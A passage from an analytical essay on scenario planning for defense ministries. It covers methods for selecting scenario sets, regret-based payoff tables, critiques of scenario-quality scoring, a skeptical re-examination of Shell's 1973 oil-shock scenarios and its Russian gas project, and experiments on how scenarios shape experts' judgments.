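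People most readily vary scenarios by how well things turn out. In *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility*, Dhami, Wicke and Önkal (2022) trained participants in an intelligence analysis technique and asked what might happen within six months if Turkey barred Syrian refugees from entering. Participants wrote three scenarios on average, which the researchers could describe as a baseline, a best case and a worst case. Such a set makes it easy for readers to choose the middle. For this reason, McBain's *Designing scenarios to guide robust decisions* recommends an even number of baseline scenarios, and prefers four to two because readers tend to treat a pair as extremes. This is a practitioner's advice, not an experimental finding, and it would not help much if all four scenarios varied only in how bad things get.

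Carlsen, in *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, describes two common faults of scenario sets: conservatism, where every scenario stays close to business as usual, and lack of balance, where cautious and extreme scenarios are mixed arbitrarily. The proposed remedy is to calculate which set of scenarios would differ most from one another. A check of established climate storylines found that they were less diverse than they could have been. Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets*, found that six major global sets did relatively well on diversity. They also found a trade-off, because adding scenarios to cover more possible futures can also add redundant ones.

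Diversity is an imperfect guide for a ministry, since two very different futures can call for the same purchase. Analysts can instead start from the plan and look for the conditions under which it fails. Lempert (2020) describes a computational method for doing this, called scenario discovery. Analysts simulate the plan over many possible futures, record where it misses its goals, and use statistical algorithms to find simple descriptions of the failures, each of which becomes a scenario.

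The analysts then have to trade off coverage, density and interpretability. Here "coverage" has a narrower meaning, the share of the plan's failures that fall inside the scenario. Density is the share of the scenario's futures in which the plan fails. Suppose the plan fails in 200 of 1,000 simulated wars. The description "short warning and closed bases" fits 150 wars, and the plan fails in 120 of them, so coverage is 60 percent and density is 80 percent. The looser description "short warning" fits 400 wars, including 180 failures. Coverage rises to 90 percent, but density falls to 45 percent, so the scenario includes more successes than failures. More conditions could raise density again, but an official might not remember a scenario with seven conditions.

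Researchers have also tried to combine the two approaches. *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) selects a few scenarios that expose a policy's weaknesses and also differ from one another. *Scenario search* (Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues, 2025) uses optimization to find sets that are diverse, plausible and comprehensive. Both methods need a simulation, which is a serious limitation in defense. If the modelers left out the possibility that an ally refuses access, no run will include it. RAND's *Enhancing Strategic Planning with Massive Scenario Generation* (2007) recognized this problem and made "not needing a good initial model" one of four measures for comparing ways of generating scenarios in bulk.

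Kwakkel, Auping and Pruyt point out in *Dynamic scenario discovery under deep uncertainty* that a handful of scenarios can hardly represent all plausible futures, but that using more may be counterproductive. Dewar and colleagues cite business experience that more than six scenarios become unwieldy and fewer than three suggest a lack of creativity. They would still accept two where planners must defend every detail, and a dozen or more where the aim is to show how much is uncertain.

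Assumption-based planning limits the number of scenarios by breaking one assumption at a time. Three vulnerable assumptions can fail in 7 combinations and ten can fail in 1,023, so examining every combination soon becomes impossible. But in war, assumptions often fail together, because an enemy who attacks without warning may do so partly to leave the allies no time to agree. RAND allows exceptions for combinations that clearly have special effects, and short warning with closed bases looks like one. Dewar does not claim that the method is complete. Scenarios built from broken assumptions are automatically relevant to the institution, and starting with the most load-bearing and vulnerable assumptions gives planners more confidence that they have considered the most important scenarios.

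### Testing decision relevance with a payoff table

Suppose the ministry has three choices. Hold keeps the current plan. Hedge keeps most of it but pays for larger munitions stocks and better airfields at home. Surge pays for a much bigger force that can fight for months without allied bases. Officials score each choice in each scenario from 0 to 10, taking costs into account. The numbers in parentheses are regrets, which are the best score in that scenario minus the choice's score.

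| Choice | Border Clash | Naval Standoff | Sudden Blockade | Closed Bases | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 9 (0) | 8 (0) | 2 (6) | 1 (8) | 8 |
| Hedge | 7 (2) | 7 (1) | 6 (2) | 5 (4) | 4 |
| Surge | 3 (6) | 4 (4) | 8 (0) | 9 (0) | 6 |

The set is relevant to the decision because Hold is best in two scenarios and Surge in the other two. If the ministry wants to minimize its largest possible regret, it should choose Hedge, which is never more than 4 points below the best choice. If the think tank had supplied only Border Clash and Naval Standoff, Hold would have won in both and the ministry would have had no reason to change anything. Surge is best in Sudden Blockade and Closed Bases, which are also the scenarios in which the plan's beliefs fail. This overlap is expected, since a belief is load-bearing only if its failure would change what the ministry should do.

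Hedge has an advantage only when the ministry uses the scenarios as a set. An official who decided what to buy for each scenario separately would never pick it, because each scenario has a better option.

As with the aircraft shelters, the ministry can compare the options without exact probabilities. Suppose Border Clash and Naval Standoff are as likely as each other, and Sudden Blockade and Closed Bases are as likely as each other. Then Hold has the highest expected score if the combined probability of Sudden Blockade and Closed Bases is below about 27 percent, Hedge if it is between about 27 and 54 percent, and Surge if it is higher.

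The table also shows how redundant scenarios can do harm. A simple average of the four scores favors Hedge, with 6.25 against 6 for Surge and 5 for Hold. If the think tank adds three more border clashes with the same scores as the original, Hold takes the lead with about 6.7 against 6.6 for Hedge, even though the additions contain no new information. The largest regrets do not change. Few ministers would calculate an average, but a minister who reads seven scenarios and sees the current plan succeed in five of them may well be reassured.

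All of this depends on the scores, which are judgments that people with a stake in the answer can dispute. A navy might give Surge a 6 in Border Clash and the treasury a 3. A sensitivity analysis, like the one on the cross-impact table, would show whether the disagreement changes which option is best.

### When the criteria conflict

A challenging scenario contradicts what its readers believe, so they are likely to find it less plausible, as the leaders of the Johnson Space Center did with commercial spaceflight. Dewar opens the 2002 book with a sketch of American officers in 1940 dismissing a Japanese air attack on a naval base in Hawaii. Screening by likelihood worsens this conflict between challenge and plausibility. RAND's 1993 report tells planners with too many vulnerable assumptions to rank each by its importance multiplied by its probability of failing, and to drop the lowest. But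 it also advises them to resist doing so, citing the Soviet threat in Europe, whose disappearance had seemed unlikely enough to be a candidate for deletion before it happened.

Scenario writers can often reduce the conflict by changing how an assumption fails. The Army used to depend on having large forces stationed in Europe. Dewar and colleagues list several ways this could have ended: the threat could have vanished, an enemy could have overrun Europe, the Europeans could have asked the Army to leave, or American voters could have demanded a withdrawal. All of these break the same assumption, but a skeptical general might accept one and dismiss another. In the invented case, a parliament that took three weeks to approve use of the bases would ruin the plan as thoroughly as the allies leaving the alliance. But the story readers accept most easily may lead them to prepare for the wrong thing.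 A general who prepared for voters to demand a withdrawal would have planned to bring the troops home but would still have assumed that there was a Soviet army to fight.

*Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) proposes going beyond both probability and plausibility in assessing risk. But dropping the plausibility requirement entirely would be risky, particularly for a ministry that chooses by largest regret. Suppose someone adds a fifth scenario, Two Wars at Once, in which Hold scores 1, Hedge 2 and Surge 10. The largest regrets become 9 for Hold, 8 for Hedge and 6 for Surge, so the recommendation changes to Surge, however unlikely the scenario is. A military service that wants a bigger budget therefore has an incentive to write such a scenario. Requiring some evidence that events of this kind can happen, even the weakest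 of the indications proposed by Wiek and colleagues, gives the treasury something specific to contest.

### Attempts to score finished sets

*Designing solutions for uncertain futures* notes that researchers have studied how to make scenarios far more than how to assess them. It offers designers a checklist, based on interviews and an expert workshop, for choosing among existing scenario sets. Scoring studies go further by having people rate actual scenarios.

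Dhami and colleagues rated their participants' refugee scenarios on completeness, relevance, plausibility, coherence and transparency. The scenarios were significantly more likely to do well on coherence than on any of the other four, so relying on a single criterion could be misleading. Participants' first scenarios were also more likely to be relevant and transparent than their later ones, which is a problem for coverage if the less obvious futures appear in the later ones. In *Measuring the Quality of Scenarios Generated using the Simple Scenarios Technique*, Önkal and Dhami (2025) applied the same five criteria to a method that defense and security organizations often use. The criteria do not include challenge to assumptions, so a set could score well on all five without contradicting anything its client believes.

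Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025), in *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method*, built a method for scoring crisis management scenarios. They drew their criteria from research on futures and foresight and added creativity, arguing that good scenarios need it as well as critical thinking. Before using the method on a research data set, they tested it with scholars and practitioners to determine its inter-rater reliability, the extent to which different people give the same scenario similar scores. They describe the method as empirically verified on this basis. Comparing scenario sets requires reliable scores, but raters with similar training can agree about a scenario and all be wrong about whether it would help a crisis manager.

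The largest of these exercises examined the many scenarios that appeared early in the COVID-19 pandemic. For *The value of mass-produced COVID-19 scenarios*, Crawford and Wright (2022) searched online and wrote to organizations, collected 262 candidates, and ended up with 213 scenarios from 43 publications. They profiled each scenario on four features of the process, such as whether decision-makers took part and whether the authors later returned to their work, and seven features of the content, such as its complexity and whether it included implications for action.

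Most of the results were poor. People working at arm's length from the organizations and communities concerned wrote 77 percent of the scenarios. Only five publications, containing 25 scenarios in total, involved decision-makers, and only five organizations revisited what they had published. About 83 percent of the scenarios were simple, often a single paragraph or a few bullet points, and 66 percent addressed a general audience. Publications most often contained three scenarios, usually a best case, a worst case and a neutral one, much like the refugee scenarios. However, 63 percent of the scenarios explored possible futures without first sorting them into desirable and undesirable ones, which Crawford and Wright count as a sign of quality.

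One publisher, the Economist Intelligence Unit, produced 48 of the 213 scenarios, so its habits have a large effect on every percentage. Crawford and Wright also report that 16 publications, or 7.5 percent of the data set, included implications for action, but that figure divides publications by scenarios. The correct share is 16 of 43 publications, or 37 percent, which is still low but much less damning. The criteria also reflect the researchers' own views. Wright had co-written the essay whose criticisms the study tested, Crawford had devised the typology behind the eleven features, and both regard participation by the people affected as part of quality. A brilliant scenario that one analyst wrote alone would therefore lose marks. Crawford and Wright did not grade plausibility or internal consistency, and they were deliberately lenient about plausibility when deciding which scenarios to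 include.

To limit bias, Crawford and Wright gave the coding to two independent raters who knew scenario planning but not the claims being tested. The raters coded every scenario separately, then met and revised their codes over several rounds until they agreed on everything. Their full agreement therefore does not show how often they agreed before they talked.

None of these studies shows that higher-scoring sets lead to better decisions. Crawford and Wright could not find out what effect their 213 scenarios had on anyone, which they call a common limitation in the field. To test a score properly, researchers would have to rate many sets before anyone used them and then compare the users' decisions. Dewar and colleagues had the same difficulty with RAND's own planning method. They wrote that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and that even following one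 plan for years would not prove it without a competing plan for comparison. Instead, they asked whether planners found the method useful, and judged it a success because parts of the Army had adopted it. For now, a ministry can use a low score to identify defects to fix, but it has no good reason to prefer a set that scores 8 to one that scores 7.

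## Shell and the 1973 oil shock

People who believe that scenarios change decisions usually point to Royal Dutch Shell. In the familiar story, Shell's planners described oil-producing countries restricting supply and the price jumping, managers prepared for it, and Shell pulled ahead of its rivals when it happened in October 1973. There is good evidence that the planners wrote such scenarios before the shock, but much weaker evidence that managers acted on them. Some of the best-known details come from articles written decades later.

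### The scenarios of 1971 and 1972

In 1965 Shell began using the Unified Planning Machinery, a computerized system that forecast its business six years ahead. That year Shell also gave a company veteran named Ted Newland "a little cubicle on the 18th floor" and vague instructions to think about the future (Wilkinson and Kupers, *Living in the Futures*, 2013). Newland's study of the world in 2000 raised the possibility that producing countries would nationalize their oil. Pierre Wack, who had experimented with scenarios at Shell's French company, joined the planners in London in 1971.

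Executives saw the first scenarios in the middle of that year. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes four. The first continued Shell's existing forecast, the second tripled producing governments' tax on oil, the third halved economic growth, and the fourth moved demand toward coal and nuclear power. Wack considered each one internally consistent, but managers could not see what to do with them. *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (Turnbull, 2022), which draws on Wack's papers and British government archives, also finds that the scenarios led to little action.

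Wack and his colleagues then asked what each producing country would want. If Saudi Arabia, for example, pumped as much oil as its customers wanted, it would earn more than it could usefully spend, and inflation would erode the savings. It would do better to leave some of the oil in the ground. Wack concluded that no country had both ample reserves and ample ability to spend the income from them. The planners therefore had reason to expect producers to restrict supply even if none were hostile to the West.

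In September 1972 Shell's planners presented six new scenarios to top management. Three of them, the A family, assumed a supply disruption around 1975, when a price agreement signed in Tehran was due for renegotiation. They differed in whether companies, governments or nobody solved the problem. The B family assumed that there would be enough oil, and the planners used it largely to show managers how much luck that would take. One B scenario, nicknamed "three miracles", required huge discoveries in every oil province, producers willing to pump as much as their customers wanted, and no wars or accidents after spare capacity had run out. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil at 30 percent in each province. If there were three provinces and the discoveries were independent, the chance of finding enough in all of them would be under 3 percent. The forecasters in Istanbul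 had found an event more convincing when it was part of a fuller story, but Wack's team broke a reassuring story into its parts to show managers how improbable it was.

The planners were less successful with the price. *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022) lists the figures in successive Shell documents. A paper from January 1971 dismissed oil above $2.75 a barrel by 1975 as inconceivable. The scenario book of January 1973 went as high as $6.15, in a scenario called "Energy Crisis". The actual price reached $13 by 1975, according to *The man who saw the future* (Art Kleiner, strategy+business, 2003). So the planners were right about the direction, expected the disruption about two years too late, and underestimated the price by more than half. This would be a mixed result for a forecast, but the scenario was very good because it contradicted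 the assumption behind Shell's plans that demand would keep growing and there would always be oil to meet it.

### What managers did before the embargo

In Wack's own account, the scenarios had less influence than in the legend. He writes that the September 1972 presentation led top management to extend scenario planning to the central offices and larger operating companies, and to warn the governments of oil-importing countries. But over the following months, "no more than a third" of Shell's critical decision centers were really acting on the scenarios. This shocked the planners, who thought they had won over many of the managers. Wack adds that the events of October 1973 soon convinced anyone who still had doubts. The oil embargo would presumably have convinced them even without the scenarios.

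Shell's decision to warn governments is the easiest to document, but it was not simply a result of the 1972 scenarios. In October 1971, David Barran, the chairman of Shell's British parent company, had already told the British prime minister, Edward Heath, to expect a world energy crisis in 10 to 25 years. Turnbull notes that BP gave a similar warning. Shell would probably have given governments some warning even without Wack's scenarios.

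Shell's ideas reached the British government partly through Heath's policy unit, which was led by a former Shell research director and employed several former or seconded Shell staff. In May 1973 the unit produced an energy report with three scenarios, the worst of which had oil at $9 a barrel. At the time, the trade department still expected prices to fall. The report is good evidence that officials used scenario work in deliberation, but that work did not leave Britain well prepared. When the embargo came, the unit concluded in its first draft on saving energy that conservation offered no solution to the immediate crisis.

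Andersson (2020), in *Ghost in a Shell*, uses Wack's archive in Oxford to argue that influencing outsiders was central to Shell's scenario work. Shell's position was under challenge from the producing countries' claim to control a limited resource and from the argument in the Club of Rome's 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* that the world economy was running into physical limits. In Andersson's reading, the scenarios helped Shell respond by repeatedly contrasting a harmonious world of open markets with a chaotic one dominated by governments. If so, they were partly a tool of persuasion, and studying their effects on Shell's own investments would miss much of their purpose. But planners' papers are better evidence of what planners hoped to achieve than of what investment committees decided, and Andersson does not examine the refinery decisions on which the business legend depends.

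### How later accounts improved the story

The most famous image in the story is "the Rapids". Wack describes a set of 1973 scenarios in which Shell was like a canoeist who hears white water around the bend. They treated the disruption as certain and only its timing, its size and people's reactions as uncertain. Jefferson writes that a colleague, Gareth Price, coined the term and that it first appeared in the scenario book of October 1974, a year after the embargo. Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani (2005), two of whom worked for Shell, also date it to 1974 in *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell*. Andersson writes that the planners started work on the Rapids in 1971, and Kleiner writes that Wack named them in 1975. The river diagram that Turnbull uses to illustrate the September 1972 talk comes from the October 1974 book.

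The date matters because the Rapids version predicts a disruption with confidence, while the January 1973 book treated one as one possibility among several. If the planners became certain only in 1974, they had the benefit of hindsight. Wack may well have made the argument earlier under another name, since Wilkinson and Kupers mention two more scenarios about an energy shortage from later in 1973. But an article from 1985 is not enough to establish what he told managers before the embargo.

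Retellings have also made the scenarios' oil price look more accurate. Kleiner's article in strategy+business has the planners warning in 1972 and early 1973 that oil could reach $10, but the highest figure Jefferson found in the January 1973 book was $6.15. Jefferson, then an economist outside Shell, had privately given its chairman, Barran, a guess of $10 to $12. People may now remember that guess as part of the scenarios.

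Jefferson is not neutral. He joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974, after the embargo began, and thought Wack and Newland were incorrigible optimists who got too much of the credit. But anyone with access to the scenario books can check the prices and dates he gives, unlike recollections about who persuaded whom.

### Refinery upgrading

The best-known business decision in the story was to upgrade Shell's refineries. A refinery turns crude oil into light products such as gasoline and heavy ones such as the fuel oil that power stations burn. Upgrading adds equipment that converts some of the heavy products into light ones. This conversion becomes more valuable when crude is expensive, because power stations can switch to coal or nuclear energy but drivers have no good substitute for gasoline. The planners worked through these differences between fuels in 1973, so their scenarios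 contained an argument for upgrading. Economics Online's *The 1973 Oil Crisis and Shell's Scenario Planning* credits the planners with helping Jan Choufoer, who coordinated Shell's refineries, win support for an upgrading policy that brought large profits in the crisis.

The timing makes this hard to believe. Wack says a new oil facility typically takes five years to bring into service. If Shell had approved new conversion equipment the month after the September 1972 presentation, the equipment would have started operating in about 1977. It could have helped when prices jumped again in 1979, but not in 1973.

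Wack also writes that Shell's companies had generally aimed for more conversion than their competitors, and had done so successfully. He gives this as an example of a common strategy that would no longer suit every country after the shock. Although Wack led the scenario work, he treated this upgrading as an existing policy that managers might need to reconsider, and did not claim it as an achievement of the scenarios.

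The scenarios may still have led Shell to upgrade more refineries, or to upgrade them sooner. A historian would need Choufoer's spending requests from before September 1972 and rivals' orders from the same years to find out, because expensive crude gave every refiner the same reason to upgrade after October 1973. Without those records, the simplest explanation is that Shell already favored conversion and then profited from it when the market changed.

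### Investing less, and buying into nuclear power

In a book about forty years of its scenarios, Shell (2013) credits the 1973 set with gains "running into the billions of dollars" from selling refineries and other installations or deciding not to replace them. Shell is praising its own method here, but the kind of influence it describes matches Jefferson's experience, in which the scenario team mainly curbed unfounded enthusiasm for heavy investment.

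Jefferson gives two dated examples. In 1975, Shell's chemicals business was considering a major expansion because sales had picked up. Jefferson used the team's medium-term scenarios to help persuade its planners that customers were only rebuilding their inventories. In 1981, senior managers in refining were pressing their planners to justify expansion, and he used a scenario called "Hard Times" to talk them out of it. The 1981 case is better evidence that scenarios influenced decisions than anything in the 1973 story, because Jefferson says what managers wanted before they heard his argument. But it is his memory of his own success, and a weak economy and very high oil prices were discouraging refinery investment anyway.

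The scenarios also encouraged Shell to invest in coal and nuclear power. In 1971, the planners had written that higher oil prices would increase the use of both, and one of that year's scenarios described a world that relied on them much more. In 1973, Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomic, the nuclear business of the American oil company Gulf, which was developing a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor. Jimmy Davidson, who headed Shell's planning at the time, later recalled that the work of Newland and close colleagues had "resulted directly" in Shell's coal and nuclear investments. The reactor proved impossible to build profitably at realistic prices, and Gulf bought Shell out in 1981.

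The head of planning attributed an expensive mistake directly to the scenarios, while the evidence for their most celebrated success is a retelling that Wack's own article contradicts. On the ladder of impact, the nuclear purchase probably reached the fourth step but failed the fifth. The scenarios may not have been decisive even in this case, since Shell had started to diversify in 1967, according to Turnbull, and Gulf had entered the nuclear business without help from Shell's planners. Still, anyone who counts the scenarios' gains should also count this loss.

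### Shell's rise in the industry

Kleiner also makes the claim most often cited as evidence that the scenarios helped Shell. He writes that *Forbes* called Shell the "Ugly Sister" of the big oil companies in the late 1960s because of its weak finances, and that Shell went on to become one of the industry's two breakout leaders. He does not say in his strategy+business article how he measured this or over which years. That omission matters because a claim about rank means little without a measure. Shell's share of the world's oil and gas production, for example, fell from 10 percent before the crises of the 1970s to less than 2 percent by 2013, according to Wilkinson and Kupers. Much of that fall presumably reflects producing countries taking over their own oil, which also hurt the other Western companies.

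Even if Shell's finances did improve more than most, that is very poor evidence about scenario planning, because a company's rank results from thousands of decisions and a good deal of luck. Kleiner also names Exxon as a leader, but does not suggest that scenarios explain its success. Shell also had a share in the 1971 discovery of the Brent oil field in the North Sea, which became far more valuable when the price of oil quadrupled.

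This story is told so often because the embargo happened. Shell's planners had produced 34 rounds of global and long-term energy scenarios and updates by 2013, and most are forgotten. In one from 1977, "Carter Miracle", President Jimmy Carter's moral leadership restored the world's confidence. Top management largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s, and the company nearly shut the team down at least three times. The 1973 case shows that planners can describe a major shock before it happens and get that description to top managers, but a single case chosen because it came true can't establish how often doing so leads to better decisions.

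### Changing managers' picture of the world

Practitioners reasonably reply that critics are looking for the wrong thing. Wack argued that every manager makes decisions using a mental model of how the world works, and that a company has a shared one. Shell's in 1972 was roughly that demand grows every year, so the company should find more oil, build more refineries and order more tankers. Managers who think this way will choose sensibly among kinds of expansion but never consider shrinking. After the disappointing response to the 1972 scenarios, Wack decided that his real job was to change this model. If he succeeded, the effects would be spread over hundreds of choices by people in dozens of countries, and few of the documents recording those choices would mention a scenario.

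The argument suits Shell particularly well because its national companies largely ran themselves. London could not order each of them to respond to an oil shock in the same way, but it could give them a common understanding of what was happening. Wilkinson, who spent nearly a decade on the scenario team, and Kupers, a former Shell executive, defend a cautious version of this view. After interviewing almost every surviving veteran of the operation, they conclude that scenarios about a specific project or country led to better decisions, but that the global ones helped "only indirectly". They also found no solid examples of Shell anticipating developments, including the oil crises of the 1970s, better than other companies did.

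Wack is right that a search for single decisions would miss a broad change in thinking. But the files would look much the same if thinking had not changed, so his theory needs to predict something else. If managers had absorbed a new view of the world before October 1973, they should have understood the shock quickly and been slow to return to their old habits.

Jefferson gives some reasons to doubt that they did. Shell's operating companies underestimated how much the shock would slow economic growth and raise inflation. By mid-1975 the company was again optimistic about a sustained recovery, so the chemicals business wanted to expand. The planners also had fixed ideas. In March 1976 Jefferson began to suspect that opposition would eventually bring down the Shah of Iran, but only one colleague on the scenario team agreed. The 1979 revolution caused the decade's second oil shock.

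These are one man's examples, and managers at other companies may have been slower still. Researchers running experiments can measure people's judgments before and after they read scenarios, but nobody did this at Shell in 1972. Wack's theory may be correct. A third of the decision centers acted on an unwelcome message, which gives the theory some support but does not show that Shell's managers changed their minds more than Exxon's did.

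### Shell and Russian gas

In *Scenario Planning, Cognition, and Strategic Investment Decisions in a Turbulent Environment*, Vecchiato (2019) looks for the same effect in a later case, with better evidence. The study follows Shell's business in Russia from 1994 to 2016, using company documents and 26 interviews conducted between 2002 and 2010. Shell led Sakhalin II, a project to develop oil and gas fields off an island in Russia's far east. In the early 2000s, Shell's planners wrote pairs of contrasting scenarios. In one global scenario, oil remained the main fuel, while in the other, gas overtook it and the equipment for liquefying and shipping gas became a great commercial advantage. In one scenario for Russia, the new president, Vladimir Putin, continued to welcome foreign investors, while in another, the government became more nationalist.

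Managers became more confident in the future of gas and more convinced that the Russian state would assert itself. Before starting the $10 billion gas phase of the project in May 2003, they asked the government for a letter promising to honor their contract. No scenario had included the events that followed. The state took full control of the gas company Gazprom and gave it an effective monopoly on exports. The authorities arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the owner of the oil company Yukos. The expected cost of Shell's project doubled to $20 billion, and in September 2006 the government suspended its environmental licenses. Within three months, Shell had agreed to let Gazprom buy control of the project and had cut its own stake from 55 to 27.5 percent. The government restored the licenses, exports began in 2009, and Shell was the only foreign company producing and exporting gas from Russia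 until late 2017.

Vecchiato argues that the scenarios helped managers respond to events they had not foreseen. Because the managers already saw the export equipment as the prize and the government as the main obstacle, they quickly understood what the suspended licenses meant and gave up half their stake to save the project. ExxonMobil, which ran the neighboring Sakhalin I project, resisted instead. In 2007 the government blocked ExxonMobil's plan to pipe gas to China, and ten years later the company was still arguing with Gazprom over the price of its gas.

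This is the best evidence in Shell's history for the mental-model argument, because it traces particular beliefs over time and includes a rival for comparison. But the paired scenarios covered both possibilities on each question, so one of each pair was bound to look right afterward. Managers also had other reasons to change their minds. Customers were signing long-term contracts for the gas, and Khodorkovsky's arrest was a clear warning to anyone doing business in Russia. When a government suspends a company's licenses, the suspension is enough to explain why the company gives way. ExxonMobil is also an imperfect comparison, since it had a different Russian partner and initially concentrated on oil.

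Vecchiato acknowledges that a single case can suggest a theory but not test it, and warns that managers who take a wrong belief from their scenarios may adapt more slowly than if they had no scenarios. That warning fits Shell's nuclear purchase of 1973. Vecchiato also repeats the legend that scenarios prepared Shell for the oil shock, citing a gas plant the company opened in Brunei in 1972. By Wack's five-year rule, Shell must have committed to that plant in about 1967, well before those scenarios.

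Opinions of the Gazprom deal have changed with events. In 2007 industry analysts called it a capitulation and thought ExxonMobil had protected its own interests much better. A decade later, after years of large profits, Vecchiato judged the deal farsighted. Shell gave up its stake in the project after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

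## Experiments, surveys and policy reviews

Since Shell's oil scenarios, researchers have measured how scenarios affect the judgments of transportation planners, students and company staff. Others have surveyed executives or reviewed what governments did with their scenarios. Most of this work measures opinions rather than decisions, and much of it has no comparison group. But it is specific enough to test some common claims, such as that scenarios cure overconfidence or make plans more flexible.

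### Transportation experts and thirty-year investments

Planning a highway has something in common with planning a fleet, since both take years to build and stay in use for decades. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, studied such choices in three one-day workshops at American transportation agencies. The participants were company owners, executives and government planners. The agencies had invited them for their knowledge of the region and told them that their answers would inform real plans. At the two workshops that measured confidence, the day went as follows:

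1. Beforehand, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment on a list, looking 30 years ahead, and how confident they were in that advice.
2. The researchers assigned each expert to one scenario at random, with a similar mix of employers in each group, and sent a description to read.
3. In the morning, groups of 10 to 15 discussed their scenario. Each expert divided 100 points among the investments according to their usefulness in that scenario, vetoed one to three as wasteful, and then answered the original questions again.
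4. In the afternoon, the groups presented their results to one another, discussed which investments did well in every scenario, and answered the questions a third time.

One of these workshops took place at a state transportation department and covered 16 investments. The other took place at an ocean port and covered 15. In the table, a judgment counts as changed if the expert changed either the advice or their confidence in it.

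| Measure | State department | Ocean port |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments changed after one scenario | 234 of 419 (56%) | 288 of 404 (71%) |
| Judgments changed after several scenarios | 189 of 343 (55%) | 198 of 285 (69%) |
| Confidence before any scenario | 46% "highly certain" | average 81.1% |
| Confidence after several scenarios | 46% "highly certain" | average 81.4% |

Most judgments changed, but average confidence did not, because some experts became more confident while others became less so. If these experts were overconfident beforehand, they were still overconfident afterward. The share of judgments in favor of investing did fall at the state department, from 80 to 73 percent.

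Experts who used a single scenario shifted their judgments toward investments that suited it. At the port, 63 percent of the changed judgments about investments that a group had found useful in its scenario became more favorable, compared with 47 percent of all changed judgments. For investments that a group had found wasteful, 69 percent became less favorable, compared with 53 percent overall. This supports the old warning against planning from one scenario, although the effect was moderate and the measure is partly circular, because the experts whose opinions changed had also voted on what was useful.

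After one scenario, experts who began with the highest level of confidence changed only about 36 percent of their judgments, compared with roughly three-quarters for the rest. Part of this gap is an artifact, since someone who is already certain can't become more so. Still, it suggests that reading one scenario is less likely to sway a minister with firm views.

Phadnis and colleagues tested flexibility at the third workshop, held at a federal agency, where 27 experts chose one of four strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure, such as ports and border crossings. The least flexible strategy was to build specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside for that type of infrastructure and decide later. After several scenarios, support for specific projects fell from 65 to 50 percent. Support for the second most flexible strategy rose from 12 to 23 percent, and for the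 most flexible from 7 to 11 percent.

This finding is the most useful one for a defense ministry, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The agencies needed everyone's advice, so no comparison group spent the day without scenarios. People who answer the same questions twice will change some answers anyway, and the port's questionnaire gave them more chances to do so because it had seven levels of confidence, while the state department's had four. The federal questionnaire also indicated which strategies were more flexible, so experts who had just spent a day considering uncertainty could guess the expected answer.

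The article also treats the 351 pairs of choices as independent, but 27 people made 13 choices each. If every expert had chosen the same strategy all 13 times, the fall from 65 to 50 percent would amount to four people changing their minds. The actual choices were somewhere between fully independent and identical, so the effect is less certain than the reported significance level implies. Chermack and colleagues, who include Phadnis, cite this research in their 2026 overview of the field as showing that scenarios help leaders develop more flexible strategies. A fairer reading is that one day of scenarios probably nudged some experts toward flexibility. The experts still chose the least flexible option half the time, and nobody reported what the agencies went on to build.

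### Confidence and framing in the laboratory

Phadnis and colleagues searched for earlier experiments on managerial judgment and found only three, all with students. Two of them were about confidence and reached opposite conclusions.

In 1993, Paul Schoemaker reported that MBA students became less sure of their forecasts after using scenarios. The students forecast quantities such as market share and gave a range around each number, and their ranges widened. In 1996, Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek asked psychology undergraduates to forecast quantities such as world population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades. Students who read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group that read none.

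The control group makes the 1996 result stronger evidence of the scenarios' effect, but the MBA students worked on questions they knew, which is closer to how institutions use scenarios. Neither direction of change is good in itself, since a wider range is an improvement only if the original was too narrow. The undergraduates' forecasts can't be checked until the 2040s.

Other evidence suggests that a story can raise confidence. *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention* (Balarezo and Nielsen, 2017), a review of 137 articles, describes a 2002 study by Lisa Sedor of financial analysts covering companies that had just reported disappointing results. The analysts made more optimistic forecasts when managers presented their plans as a scenario. This fits the Istanbul experiment, in which forecasters gave higher probabilities to the fuller story. A ministry should therefore worry about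 the effect of a single persuasive scenario, particularly one written by the service seeking the funding.

Schoemaker thought his scenarios worked by exploiting the same error. A detailed story makes an extreme outcome seem more likely, so people stretch their ranges to include it. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, doubt this explanation. They report failing to reproduce Schoemaker's finding in a similar experiment, and they count the transportation workshops as another failure. But the workshops are a poor test because Phadnis and colleagues measured confidence in yes-or-no advice, not the width of a numerical range. Derbyshire and colleagues also say that both studies involved writing narratives, but the transportation experts read scenarios the project had already prepared.

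The third student experiment produced a clearer benefit. Framing bias is the tendency for people's choices to depend on how the same facts are worded. A general might support a maintenance plan described as keeping 70 of 100 aircraft flying but oppose the same plan described as leaving 30 on the ground. In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) found in an experiment with 252 graduate management students that scenario planning reduced this bias. It also improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did. This comparison is useful because an institution that gives up scenarios will presumably plan in some other way. But Phadnis and colleagues note that the students rated their own decisions, so the result on decision quality shows only that they were more satisfied with them.

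In 2025, Derbyshire and colleagues tested how instructions affect the people who write scenarios. Participants in a simulated exercise assigned extreme values to the forces driving a scenario, after being asked for "probable", "plausible" or "surprising" outcomes. They gave significantly more extreme values when asked for surprising outcomes, but "probable" and "plausible" produced about the same values. Wiek and colleagues had good reasons for distinguishing plausibility from probability, but scenario writers may not apply the distinction just because the instructions use a different word. A ministry that asks for plausible futures may get probable ones, with poor coverage of the extremes. Asking for surprises seems to help, though a more extreme scenario is not necessarily more useful.

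### Exercises inside companies

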